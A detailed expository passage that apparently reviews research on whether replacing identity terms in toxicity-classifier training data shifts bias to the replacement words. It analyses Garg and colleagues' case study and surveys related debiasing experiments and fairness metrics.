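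Substitution might therefore duplicate bias. "Muslim" could keep its association from pretraining while "being" acquired a new one from the edited comments, which would increase the total bias, contrary to the energy analogy. It would not help much that "being" was harmless in the pretraining texts, because Steed and colleagues found in a statistical analysis of their classifiers that the fine-tuning data explained more of the bias than pretraining did. A 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic mentions of a term was associated with a 6.3% higher false positive rate, while a large increase in the pretrained model's negative sentiment towards the term was associated with a 3.7% higher rate.

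Prior knowledge of grammar could make the problem worse. "Being" is very common in English, but mainly as a form of the verb "be", as in "stop being rude". A classifier based only on which words occur would pool these uses with the edited ones, and the harmless verbs would dilute the association. A model that can tell the noun from the verb could keep the two uses separate. Suppose that only 20 of the common word's 1,600 texts used it as a noun, and that 2 of these were toxic. The toxic share for the noun after the edit would be 282 ÷ 420 = 67%, almost as high as for the original word.

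### Context words and word pairs

The association may also move to words other than the replacement. A comment that attacks Muslims may mention a mosque, and substitution leaves "mosque" in place. If 60 of the 80 comments with "mosque" were toxic before the edit, that proportion stays the same. With "muslim" gone, "mosque" might get more weight because it is now one of the best remaining clues. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018, a different Garg) warn that their own method, which replaces identity terms with a tag, has this problem. A classifier can still discriminate through other signals associated with the term, and swapping single words cannot deal with pairs of sentences like "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple".

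A classifier can sometimes infer the missing word better from a pair of words than from either word alone. "Being" and "mosque" in the same comment indicate it fairly well, and harmless uses of "being" elsewhere don't lower the pair's toxic share. Badjatiya and colleagues observed that bias towards a word such as "women" spreads to phrases that contain it, such as "women are", and even to fragments like "omen". They took this as a reason to treat only single words. But WordNet lists words in their base forms, so unless the developer restores the endings, "women are" becomes something like "person are". People rarely write that, so nearly every text containing the new phrase will have been edited, and the phrase's toxic share will be close to that of "women are" before the edit.

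A low score for "being" on its own therefore would not prove that the association was gone. Experiments with other ways of removing a word's influence give some idea of how much such substitutes matter.

### Rewriting the input or leaving it alone

How the shift affects users depends on whether the developer applies the same substitution to new texts, which amounts to input rewriting, or passes them to the deployed classifier unchanged.

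With input rewriting, "a muslim moved in next door" reaches the classifier as "a being moved in next door", so the two sentences must get the same score. In the example with the rare replacement, both words would have a toxic rate of 58%, down from 70% for the sensitive word and up from 10% for the replacement. A harmless comment containing either word could still be flagged.

Garg, Perot and colleagues observed something like this. They replaced 35 identity terms with a single IDENTITY tag in a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, a method they call blindness. The tag is a new symbol with no harmless uses of its own, so n_a is zero and its toxic share is simply the pooled share for the 35 terms. By itself, the tag scored 0.54. The scores for some short, harmless sentences changed as follows:

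| Sentence | Before | With the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the original classifier would flag only the first sentence, and the new one would flag the first four. "Christian" was not among the 35 terms, so the sentence containing it did not get the tag. The method brought no benefit for terms outside the list. Replacing one such term with another changed the score by an average of 0.090 with the method and 0.091 without it.

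The method performed better overall than the short sentences suggest. On comments that contained the listed terms, Garg, Perot and colleagues found that methods which narrowed the differences between terms got better at recognising harmless comments and worse at catching toxic ones. Part of this loss is unavoidable when toxicity depends on which group is named. "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "that's so straight", but a classifier that receives the same tag in both cannot tell them apart.

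Without input rewriting, the finished classifier receives the word "muslim", which appeared in none of its labelled examples. The word's score then depends on how the classifier handles such words. If the vocabulary comes only from the edited training texts, the classifier may treat "muslim" like any other unknown word, such as a rare surname or a typing error. If the classifier uses ready-made word embeddings, as the one by Badjatiya and colleagues did, "muslim" still has a position close to related words, and its score may follow theirs. A pretrained language model may rely on what it learnt in pretraining, as RoBERTa apparently did with "gay".

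In this arrangement, a new association with "being" affects people who use that word, perhaps in a comment about human beings or living beings, and who have no connection with the group whose name the developer set out to protect. It does not directly affect comments that contain "muslim".

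## The experiment that reported a shift

The claim that substitution shifts bias rests on a short case study in the survey. Garg and colleagues objected that Badjatiya and colleagues had reported bias only for the sensitive words (the set W), without discussing the replacement terms (the set A). So Garg and colleagues repeated the WordNet substitution and measured bias for both sets before and after it.

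They used Waseem and Hovy's tweets, of which they had about 15,000. Their classifier was BERTweet, a language model pretrained on tweets, which they chose for its strong results on other Twitter tasks. They trained it once on the original tweets and once on tweets edited by the WordNet-3 scheme. The scheme replaced 21 words with three:

| Replacement term | Sensitive words it replaced |
|---|---|
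| being | muslim, prophet, woman, christian, girl, terrorist, slave, man, child, driver |
| someone | feminist, civilian, liar, comedian, god |
| state | hate, slavery, hatred, want, truth, freedom |

Some of these mergers are drastic. "Slavery" and "freedom" become the same word, and "not every muslim is a terrorist" becomes "not every being is a being".

For each classifier, the team then computed pinned bias (PB) for both sets of words:

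| Words tested | PB, trained on original tweets | PB, trained on edited tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 21 sensitive words (W) | 0.027 | 0 |
| 3 replacement terms (A) | 0.002 | 0.016 |

Garg and colleagues concluded that the bias had moved from W to A. They added that this could harm the non-toxic class, because people mostly use words like "being" and "someone" in harmless comments. They called the study a proof of concept, but expected the other replacement strategies in the 2019 paper to shift bias in the same way. Two of them were less guarded when they summarised the team's survey for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in March 2022, and wrote of "having discovered that biases can easily be transformed from one form to another".

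### How much bias moved

Average PB fell by 0.027 for the 21 sensitive words (W) and rose by 0.014 for the 3 replacement terms (A). Summed over the words, PB fell by 21 × 0.027 = 0.567 in W and rose by 3 × 0.014 = 0.042 in A, so the increase was only about 7% of the decrease. The averages alone might suggest that about half of the bias moved, because they don't reflect the different numbers of words.

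The sum also has a weakness, because it gives rare and common words equal weight. People write "being" and "someone" far more often than "prophet" or "comedian", so a small rise in the scores of the replacement terms could affect many more texts. If the replacement terms were about 13.5 times as common as the sensitive words (0.567 ÷ 0.042), the gain would roughly equal the loss after weighting each word by its frequency. "Being" is probably more than 13.5 times as common as "prophet", but "man", "girl" and "want" are everyday words too, and Garg and colleagues give no word counts. A higher score for "being" on its own also doesn't mean that every tweet containing it scores higher by the same amount.

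The figures are also hard to interpret because the case study does not state the reference value. In their definition of PB, Garg and colleagues give the smaller of 0.5 and the word's own score as an example. This version, called PB-asym, counts only the part of a score above 0.5, and it is the most likely choice. If the reference value were always 0.5, a PB of zero would mean that all 21 sensitive words scored almost exactly 0.5, which is hard to believe. If it were the set's average score, a PB of zero would mean that all 21 words had the same score, which could happen if the classifier scored them all close to zero.

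Suppose the team used PB-asym. Then at least two of the sensitive words scored above 0.5 before the substitution, since a single word can add at most 0.5 to the total of 0.567, and none did afterwards. The replacement terms' total excess over 0.5 rose from 0.006 to 0.048, so at least one of them scored slightly above 0.5 before the substitution and none scored above 0.55 after it. A single word whose score rose from 0.506 to 0.548 would produce the published figures. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have flagged that word on its own both before and after the substitution.

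That would be a small shift. In the example that Badjatiya and colleagues gave of a sensitive word, "muslims" scored 0.81.

### Chance, and the choice of words

A change of this size could come from retraining alone. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order of the texts, so two classifiers trained on identical tweets will score a word differently. Badjatiya and colleagues averaged ten runs for this reason. Garg and colleagues give one figure for each condition and mention no repeated runs. Elsewhere in the survey, they criticise a study of annotators for the same omission, saying it leaves unclear how much the results depend on random initialisation.

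With only three replacement terms, a chance result for one word counts for a third of the average. The study also had no control words, which would be about as common as the replacement terms but not involved in the substitution. If control words such as "anyone" and "thing" had risen as much as "being" did, there would be no reason to attribute the rise to the substitution.

The choice of sensitive words creates a different problem. About a third of the 21 are identity terms, such as "muslim", "christian" and "woman", and others, such as "driver" and "want", look incidental. But the list also includes "hate", "hatred", "terrorist" and "liar", whose meanings are some evidence of hostility. A link between "hatred" and the toxic label is at least partly justified, so removing it is not clearly an improvement. The published figures are averages, so they do not show whether the bias that disappeared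 was attached to "muslim" or to "hatred".

Replacing such words also removes evidence of abuse. If the program replaces verbs as well as nouns, "I hate that woman" becomes "I state that being". A classifier trained on the edited tweets might therefore be worse at recognising abuse and give lower scores in general, which would reduce PB on the sensitive words without making the classifier fairer. Comparing accuracy before and after the replacement would help to rule this out, but the case study reports only PB.

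The data are also unusual because three people wrote most of the abusive tweets. The associations of "prophet" or "slave" may reflect how one person wrote, and another collection could give quite different results for the same 21 words.

Nobody appears to have published a replication as of December 2026. In the first preprint version of the survey, Garg and colleagues stated the hypothesis without linking it to the conservation of energy. They later added that link and a proposed remedy, but the four PB values stayed the same. The survey came out in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023. Masud's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying the Role of Contextual Signals for Modelling Hateful Text* (2025), covers the case study in about a page of an appendix. Another appendix reports separate experiments on how the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, affects pretrained models for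 hate speech detection.

### Whether the two teams tested the same thing

The complaint that Badjatiya and colleagues never tested the replacement terms holds only if they gave the trained classifier the sensitive words unchanged. They may have applied the substitution to the test words too, which would amount to input rewriting.

One remark in the 2019 paper suggests that the test words reached the classifier as part-of-speech tags. Badjatiya and colleagues explain a nonzero bias score by pointing out that "gay" was tagged as an adjective. With tags as input, words that all became NOUN would get identical scores, and a word that became an adjective tag could get a different one. If the classifier had received the word "gay" itself, its tag would have been irrelevant.

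The results for averaged embeddings are consistent with this. On the hand-made list of about fifty identity terms, Badjatiya and colleagues report a PB-mean of 0.0000, so the classifier gave every term the same score, to within rounding. That would be very unlikely unless the classifier received all the terms as the same symbol. This result alone does not prove that the team rewrote the test words, because a classifier may also treat every word missing from its training texts as one "unknown" word. The remark about "gay" is evidence for rewriting, since an unknown word's part of speech would make no difference.

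Garg and colleagues, by contrast, seem to have entered the sensitive words unchanged. If they had rewritten them, ten of the 21 words would have reached the classifier as "being", five as "someone" and six as "state". PB on W would then have been a weighted average of the distances for those three terms, which add up to 3 × 0.016 = 0.048. That average would be lowest, at 0.048 × 5/21 = 0.011, if the whole distance belonged to "someone", and highest, at 0.048 × 10/21 = 0.023, if it all belonged to "being". The published value of 0 is outside this range.

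Both conclusions are inferences from the published results. The 2019 paper links to the team's code, which would be the best evidence of how they treated the test words.

If the inferences are right, the complaint is only partly justified. When a program changes "muslim" to "person" before scoring, it scores "person". If Badjatiya and colleagues handled hypernyms in the same way as tags, the bias they reported for W after substitution would be the bias on the replacement terms, with more weight on terms that replaced more words. On the Wikipedia comments, that bias was very small on average for the hand-made list after WordNet-5. On the tweets, it was still large for the skewed-occurrence list, but this does not show a shift, because WordNet probably had no replacement for many of those words.

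The 2019 results lack a baseline for the replacement terms. Finding out whether substitution made the classifier harsher on "person" requires the untreated classifier's score for "person". Garg and colleagues supplied that comparison for their three terms, and it remains the main contribution of their experiment.

The difference in test conditions also affects what the improvement on W means. In the 2022 study, the score for "muslim" shows how a pretrained classifier treats a word that was absent from its labelled examples. If the team used PB-asym, no sensitive word scored above 0.5 under these conditions. This is mildly encouraging, given that RoBERTa still classified "gay" as toxic in a similar test by Steed and colleagues. But the result would be the same even if "muslim" had scored 0.45 and "driver" 0.02.

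### Would other replacements behave the same way?

Garg and colleagues tested only hypernyms, so their expectation about the other strategies is untested. The counts in the training data partly support it, because any replacement takes the original word's place in toxic texts, but the consequences would depend on which word is used.

A part-of-speech tag, like the IDENTITY tag, has no harmless uses of its own to weaken the association. However, people do not write "NOUN" in their comments, so unless the developer also rewrites the input, the classifier will rarely encounter the tag and the association will do little direct harm. The same is true of the dummy tag in the averaged-embedding strategy, but that tag's embedding lies among those of words for religious groups, so a classifier that learns to penalise it might also penalise words with similar embeddings.

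Replacing "muslim" with random near neighbours would cause a different problem, because words such as "hindu" and "christian" would each appear in some of the toxic texts that had contained "muslim". The shift for any one word would be smaller than if a single term replaced "muslim" in all of them, but it would affect other religious groups, whereas "being" at least names no group that people single out for abuse.

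### The proposed remedy

Garg and colleagues suggest following the substitution with Dixon and colleagues' method of adding harmless texts to the training data. The developer would replace "muslim" with "being", then collect posts that contain "being" from a social network such as Twitter and add them. Garg and colleagues prefer this to collecting posts that contain "muslim" because they expect too many of those to be toxic. A random sample of posts with "being" should contain much less abuse.

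The earlier example of a rare replacement shows how this could work. After the edit, 290 of the 500 texts containing the replacement were toxic, compared with 20% of all texts in the collection. If 5% of new posts with the replacement were toxic, adding about 1,270 of them would lower the word's toxic share to 20%. But if 40% of new posts with the original word were toxic, no number of them could bring that word's toxic share below 40%.

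Garg and colleagues describe adding new posts "directly", which suggests that nobody would label them first. In that case, the developer would presumably treat them all as harmless, and about 60 of the 1,270 would have the wrong label. That many errors may be acceptable if it saves the cost of annotation.

"Being" is a poor word to search for, though, because most posts that contain it use it as a verb. In the earlier example of a common replacement, only 20 of 1,600 texts used it as a noun. At that rate, about 16 of 1,270 new posts would use it as a noun, compared with 280 toxic texts in which "being" replaces "muslim". Posts that use the verb would still help a classifier that ignores context, but BERTweet might distinguish the verb from the noun. A search for "human being" would find more nouns, but in a narrow range of phrases. "Someone" would be easier to balance, since it nearly always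 refers to a person.

A developer willing to add texts could skip the substitution. Dixon and colleagues took their harmless examples from Wikipedia articles, where a word like "muslim" is far less likely to be part of an insult than on a social network. Such texts give the classifier evidence about the word itself, although they do not read much like tweets. The remedy would have to work better than this simpler option to be worth the extra step. Garg and colleagues call the remedy a feasible next step but report no trial of it, and nobody else appears to have published one.

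## What other ways of removing a word's influence have shown

Researchers have tried many other ways to stop classifiers from relying on particular words. The experiments below show how often an association survived the removal of its most obvious source, at least in the models tested, nearly all of which date from before 2025. None of the experiments compares a replacement term's score before and after a substitution, so they bear only indirectly on whether bias shifts to the replacement.

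### Giving some examples more weight

*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) left the wording of the training data alone and changed only how much each example counted. It used tasks in which no single word should reveal the answer, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In practice, single words often do. In SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, 2,368 training examples with the word "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not.

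To weaken such links, a program searches for a set of weights such that, for every common word and every label,

(weight of examples with the word and the label) / (weight of all examples with the word) = 1 / (number of labels)

SNLI has three labels, so contradictions should make up a third of the weight for "nobody". Each of the 13 exceptions would then have to count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. The program has to balance 3,866 words at once in SNLI, and each example contains several of them, so it can only approximate this balance. It reduced the average skew of single words in three of the four datasets. It increased the skew in the fourth, which already had little, and Serrano and colleagues left that dataset out of the later tests.

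They then checked whether models trained with the new weights still relied on single words. For each label, they took the 50 words most strongly tied to it and separated the test examples containing those words by whether they had the word's usual label or a different one. A model that ignores such cues should be about equally accurate on both groups. They calculated the probability, p, of seeing at least the observed accuracy on the usual-label group if the model's errors were spread at random.

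The team fine-tuned the pretrained model RoBERTa three times on each version of the data, and the effect of reweighting depended on the dataset. On SNLI, the evidence that the model relied on single words became weaker but was still very strong, with the highest p of the three runs rising from 2.2 × 10⁻²³ to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. On a set of question pairs from the website Quora, p was still no higher than 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ after reweighting. On QNLI, a dataset of questions and possible answers, the evidence was weak even before reweighting, and afterwards the test no longer detected any reliance (p was between 0.26 and 0.76).

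Pretraining cannot explain all of the bias that remained, because networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data also relied on the words in all three datasets. On the Quora data, the evidence was stronger than before. However, a p-value does not measure the size of a bias, because with thousands of test examples a small difference in accuracy can produce a very small p-value.

Serrano and colleagues also examined 200 randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring words in each dataset. The table gives the average gap between the label shares for a word or pair and those for the whole dataset:

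| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| Quora | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The skew of single words fell while the skew of word pairs rose, doubling in SNLI. Serrano and colleagues suggest that models may have relearned the single-word associations through these pairs. That would be a kind of shift from words to phrases, but they did not test the explanation directly.

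Part of the increase may come from the weights themselves. Suppose a word pair occurs in ten examples, five with each of two labels. If one example has ten times the weight of each of the others, its label gets 14/19 of the total weight, or 74%. Most word pairs in any dataset are rare, so a few heavily weighted examples could have a large effect on the average. Word substitution doesn't change the weights, so it wouldn't cause this problem, though it does create unusual pairs, such as "person are".

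Another of the team's explanations is that a model may generalise poorly from only 13 exceptions against 2,368 varied contradictions, however much weight the exceptions get. The remedy of adding harmless posts that contain the replacement term would increase variety as well as weight.

### One symbol for many words

Garg, Perot and colleagues compared their IDENTITY tag, which replaces 35 listed terms, with counterfactual logit pairing, which keeps the words. During training, this second method copies a comment, swaps its identity term for another chosen at random, and adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two versions. The penalty trains the classifier to treat the terms more alike.

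Both methods achieved that. On short harmless comments, swapping one listed term for another changed the original classifier's score by 0.140 on average. The change was zero with the tag and 0.002 with the strongest penalty. But the two methods gave the terms very different scores. An identity term on its own scored 0.12 on average with the penalty and 0.54 with the tag. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" each scored 0.14 with the penalty and 0.61 with the tag. "Some people are Christian", whose identity term was not on the list, also scored 0.14 with the penalty.

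A classifier can therefore treat a group of terms alike without giving all of them a high score. Since the two methods used the same comments and the same list of terms, this is some evidence that merging words into one symbol has a drawback of its own. The advantage over merging was less clear on real comments. With either method, differences between identity terms in the share of harmless comments correctly passed fell by about half, while differences in the share of toxic comments caught grew from 0.082 to about 0.11.

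The penalty also made the classifier miss some abuse. Among the toxic test comments with identity terms, the new classifier missed 83 that the original caught, and caught only 20 that the original missed. One of the researchers judged that the toxicity of 27 of the 83 depended on which group the comment named.

### Deleting the comments or hiding the words

Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) compared substitution with deletion in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*. They had developed a way to find words that classifiers mishandle in countries such as India and Nigeria, and tested whether simple treatments would fix the problem. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on public comments with toxicity ratings and selected 120 suspect words that each occurred in at least ten toxic and ten non-toxic comments.

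In one treatment, the team deleted every training comment that contained any of the words. In another, they kept the comments but replaced the words with the model's symbol for an unknown word. In the third, they further trained the already trained classifier on a subset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments for each word.

| Treatment | AUC for comments with the word | AUC for harmless comments with the word against toxic ones without it | Score gap for harmless comments | F1 |
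|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Deletion | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Unknown-word symbol | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Balanced further training | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

Higher values are better for every measure except the score gap, which is larger when harmless comments with the word tend to score differently from harmless comments without it. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags.

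Deletion and substitution both lowered F1 and made four of the five bias measures slightly worse, including the three in the table. Neither classifier had seen the words in a labelled comment, so Ghosh and colleagues think the bias probably came from DistilBERT's pretraining. Steed and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after removing identity terms from RoBERTa's fine-tuning data. The bias measures changed by only about 0.01 to 0.03, which is better evidence that the bias persisted than that it grew.

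Deleting the words had almost the same effect on their scores as replacing them with the unknown-word symbol, even though deletion leaves no symbol that could pick up an association. The scores for the original words therefore do not show whether the symbol became a sign of toxicity, and the team's main results include no score for the symbol itself. Any such association would probably do little direct harm, because DistilBERT breaks unfamiliar words into smaller known pieces and so rarely needs the symbol for real comments.

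The effect of substitution also varied by type of word, which the averages don't show. Ghosh and colleagues grouped the words by how they changed the scores of template sentences. They then measured the AUC for separating harmless comments that contain the word from toxic comments that don't. Substitution lowered this AUC from 0.90 to 0.86 in the group with terms such as "muslim", "hindu" and "feminist", but raised it from 0.71 to 0.82 in the group made up mostly of insults. Substitution therefore helped most with words whose link to toxicity was largely justified, which fits Ramponi and Tonelli's conclusion that no single treatment suits every kind of artifact.

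An experiment that hid identity terms during pretraining had a more encouraging result. Models like BERT learn by predicting hidden words from their context. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, reset all of BERT's layers except the word embedding layer, repeated this pretraining on the texts of a hate speech dataset, and then fine-tuned the model on the labels. Every hateful example in the fine-tuning data contained a harmless identity term such as "woman" or "black", which strongly encouraged the model to rely on those terms.

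Chiang measured the false positive rate on a test set of 602 texts that contained such terms:

| Pretraining | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Ordinary, with random words hidden | 25.1% |
| Identity terms never hidden | 32.5% |
| Identity terms replaced with the unknown-word symbol | 21.7% |

Ordinary pretraining nearly halved the rate, although the labelled data still linked identity terms to hate. Chiang's explanation is that a model that has learned to predict an identity term from its context later attends more to the context. Replacing the terms reduced the rate by another 3.4 points, but that is less than twice the typical variation between runs (about 2 points).

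An association can therefore weaken without any change to the labelled examples, which fits poorly with the idea that bias is conserved. But Chiang's experiment is not a good test of whether substitution shifts bias. Pretraining uses no hate speech labels, so the symbol could not become linked to them at that stage, and Chiang did not measure the symbol's score.

### Milder words in the input only

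Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, replaced words in the texts they gave to trained classifiers but left the training data unchanged. They were studying why classifiers so often flag tweets in African American English. They trained one BERT classifier on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues, and another on a different Twitter dataset. From 50,000 tweets probably in African American English, they took about 6,000 with swear words and replaced those words with milder ones of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass".

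| Classifier and label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson data, "offensive" | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson data, "hate" | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Other data, "abusive" | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Other data, "hate" | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Since the classifiers never trained on the reworded tweets, the milder words could not pick up a new association from them. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of rewriting the input, and that effect was large. The first classifier still labelled 64% of the reworded tweets offensive, compared with 28% of all 50,000 tweets. Incomplete rewording may explain some of these labels. Harris and colleagues inspected 50 tweets and found that the program had removed every swear word and kept the meaning in only 78%. The rest of a tweet can also contain words that the classifier associates with abuse.

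Rewording occasionally made the label harsher. The first classifier moved 58 tweets from "normal" to "offensive" or "hate" and 108 from "offensive" to "hate", which is almost 3% of the sample. The second classifier gave harsher labels to 362 tweets, or about 6%. In one tweet, the program changed two words to "people" and "man", and the first classifier's label went from "offensive" to "hate", while the second's went from "abusive" to "normal". Rewording may make a label harsher because swear words in the Davidson data are a strong sign of the "offensive" class in particular, so removing them leaves "hate" as the more likely of the two. A milder word can therefore lead to a harsher label even when nobody has retrained the classifier, and a test of bias shift needs to separate this effect from any change caused by training on edited texts.

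### Proxies that the edit leaves in place

After a word is deleted, a classifier can often get the same information from the rest of the text. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from online biographies, with and without explicit signs of gender such as first names and pronouns. Even without these signs, the classifiers correctly identified women and men in the same occupation at different rates, because other words in the biographies acted as proxies for gender.

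The same could happen with "mosque" when a program removes "muslim" from comments. To show that bias had moved, a developer would have to compare the effect of "mosque" on the score before and after the edit, since a biased result after the edit would not be enough.

Word embeddings can preserve proxies in a less visible form. A common way to debias them is to find the direction in which the embeddings of word pairs like "he" and "she" differ, and remove that component from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) summarizes an examination of the results in *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019): the method can remove the bias along that direction but tends to leave the biased words clustered together. For example, "nurse" and "receptionist" might both end up halfway between "he" and "she" but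 remain close to each other and to other words that used to lean towards "she". A program given the former leanings of a few of these words could still infer those of their neighbours.

Gonen and Goldberg's result is a reason to check the neighbouring words too. It does not show that Badjatiya and colleagues' averaged-embedding strategy fails, because it concerns gender stereotypes and a different operation.

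In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether debiased embeddings lead to a fairer classifier. They applied hard debiasing, which removes the bias component entirely, and soft debiasing, which only reduces it, to three sets of ready-made embeddings (word2vec, FastText and GloVe). They then trained classifiers on 83,077 tweets with information about the writers' gender and race, and on 44,671 posts with information about the groups targeted. With these data, they could check whether a classifier wrongly flagged some writers more than others and whether it missed more of the hatred against some groups.

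Debiasing often had a large effect on the embeddings. In FastText, a measure of stereotyped analogies such as "male is to doctor as female is to nurse" fell from 0.532 to 0.220 with either hard or soft debiasing, where zero means no association. The effects on the classifiers were much less consistent. They varied by group, embedding and type of error, and most were not statistically significant. In one of the few significant results, both methods made a word2vec classifier more likely to miss hatred against women relative to hatred against men (p = 0.041 for hard and 0.042 for soft debiasing). With so many comparisons, one would expect some results at that level by chance.

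The effect was probably weak because the labelled posts still contained the same words with the same labels. The team kept the embeddings fixed during training, but the debiased embeddings for "woman" and "man" still differed from those for other words, so the rest of the network could learn from the posts to associate these two words with hate.

### When less bias in one area means more in another

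The studies furthest from word substitution concern large language models that generate text or answer questions. Researchers test whether reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, makes another kind worse, which they often call bias spillover. Its causes differ from those of bias shift. A developer can trace a new association with "being" to the edited texts by counting them. If training a model to avoid gender stereotypes makes it worse at questions about people's appearance, the change presumably comes from parts of the model that deal with both subjects, since no word for appearance has replaced a word for gender.

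Spillover harms another group of people, whereas a shift to "being" affects anyone who uses that ordinary word. A benchmark with questions about religion, race and disability could detect spillover, but its designers would have no reason to include "being". Evidence of spillover is therefore a reason to test for side effects outside a treatment's target, but it gives no estimate of how often replacement terms acquire a bias or how strong that bias would be.

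Chand and colleagues ran the broadest test. They applied four debiasing techniques to each of ten language models with between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, targeting gender, race, religion and profession in separate runs. Two of the techniques removed a bias direction from the model's internal activity, much as is done with word embeddings. A third edited some of the model's parameters, and the fourth added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to avoid bias. The researchers tested the model from each of the 160 runs in all four areas.

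Only 20.6% of the runs brought a statistically significant improvement in the area that the technique targeted. In the other areas, 31.5% of the checks showed a significant deterioration. These figures sound damning, but the score behind them mixes bias with competence. For each test item, the model judges how probable three sentences are as continuations of a context: a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated sentence. The score is

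ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

where LMS is the percentage of items in which the model prefers at least one of the two meaningful sentences to the unrelated one, and SS is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. An unbiased model would have an SS of 50.

A model can therefore become less biased and still get a lower score. With an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60, the score is 90 × 40/50 = 72. If debiasing lowers the SS to 58 but also lowers the LMS to 80, the score falls to 80 × 42/50 = 67.2. The techniques looked better when measured by SS alone. Parameter editing reduced the preference for stereotypes in the target area in 72.5% of runs, though removing a bias direction at a single layer did so in only 35%. The results for religion, where the spillover was largest in both directions, come from just 78 test items, so changing one answer moves the SS by 1.3 points.

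Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used a simpler design. They trained three models from 2023 and 2024 (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to prefer unbiased answers to 3,847 questions about gender, and then tested them on questions about other characteristics. Half of the test questions were ambiguous. For example, a model might read about two candidates for a teaching job, with nothing about their abilities, and then have to say which one is a bad teacher. The right answer is that one cannot know. The other half included enough information to answer.

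When the researchers combined both halves, every model improved on every characteristic, so there was no sign of spillover. For physical appearance, however, the combined figures concealed a decline on the ambiguous questions:

| Model | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after | Answerable, before | Answerable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 43.3% | 68.0% | 88.2% |
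| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

Llama also got worse at ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (by 5.6 points) and disability (by 4.0 points). All three models improved on ambiguous questions about race, Llama by 11.6 points.

Paraschou and colleagues interpret the declines as bias spillover. The table also fits a simpler explanation, that the training made the models more likely to name a person when asked about appearance. That would raise accuracy on answerable questions and lower it on ambiguous ones. On an ambiguous question, naming anyone counts as a mistake, whether or not the choice fits a stereotype, so lower accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model has become more prejudiced. Training the same models on an equal number of questions unrelated to gender or any other social group would help distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy on ambiguous questions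 about appearance fell just as much, the gender training would not be the cause.

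## Why tests on the original words can miss a shift

Suppose a developer replaces "muslim" with "being" in the training texts, retrains the classifier and finds that "muslim" now gets a low score. Without input rewriting, the score would probably have dropped whether the association moved to "being" or disappeared, so the low score doesn't show which happened.

Imagine a classifier that treats every word missing from its training texts as the same unknown word, with a score of 0.10:

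| Word | Before the substitution | After, if the association moved | After, if it disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| muslim | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| being | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

A test on "muslim" gives 0.10 in both cases, as would a test on a made-up word such as "blick". A high score would be more informative because it would suggest that an association from pretraining had survived, as one apparently did for "gay" in RoBERTa. But no score for "muslim" can show whether bias shifted to "being".

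### Template sentences and their word lists

Many tests use whole sentences instead of single words. Badjatiya and colleagues took their template sentences from Dixon and colleagues. One harmless example is "I am a gay person, ask me anything", and one toxic example is "gay people are gross and universally terrible". All of the roughly fifty identity terms appear in the same sentences, so differences in the results must come from the terms themselves.

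To summarise those differences, Dixon and colleagues compared the error rates for each term t with the rates for the whole test set:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNR_t|

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of toxic texts that the classifier fails to flag, and each sum runs over the terms on the list. If the false positive rate is 60% for "gay" and 5% for each of 49 other terms, the overall rate is 6.1%. "Gay" adds 0.539 to the FPR sum and the other terms add 0.011 each, for a total of 1.08.

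Both measures depend on a threshold, so the team also devised pinned AUC. For each term, they combined a sample of sentences containing it with an equally large sample from the whole test set, and calculated the AUC of the combination:

pinned AUC_t = AUC(sample with t + sample of everything)

Pinned AUC equality difference = Σ |AUC − pinned AUC_t|

Pinned AUC includes a general sample because a classifier can rank the sentences about one group correctly while scoring all of them too high. In a simulated example, comments with "tall", "average" and "short" each had an AUC of 0.93 when measured separately, even though those with "short" got much higher scores. Pinned AUC was 0.84 for "tall" and "average" but 0.79 for "short".

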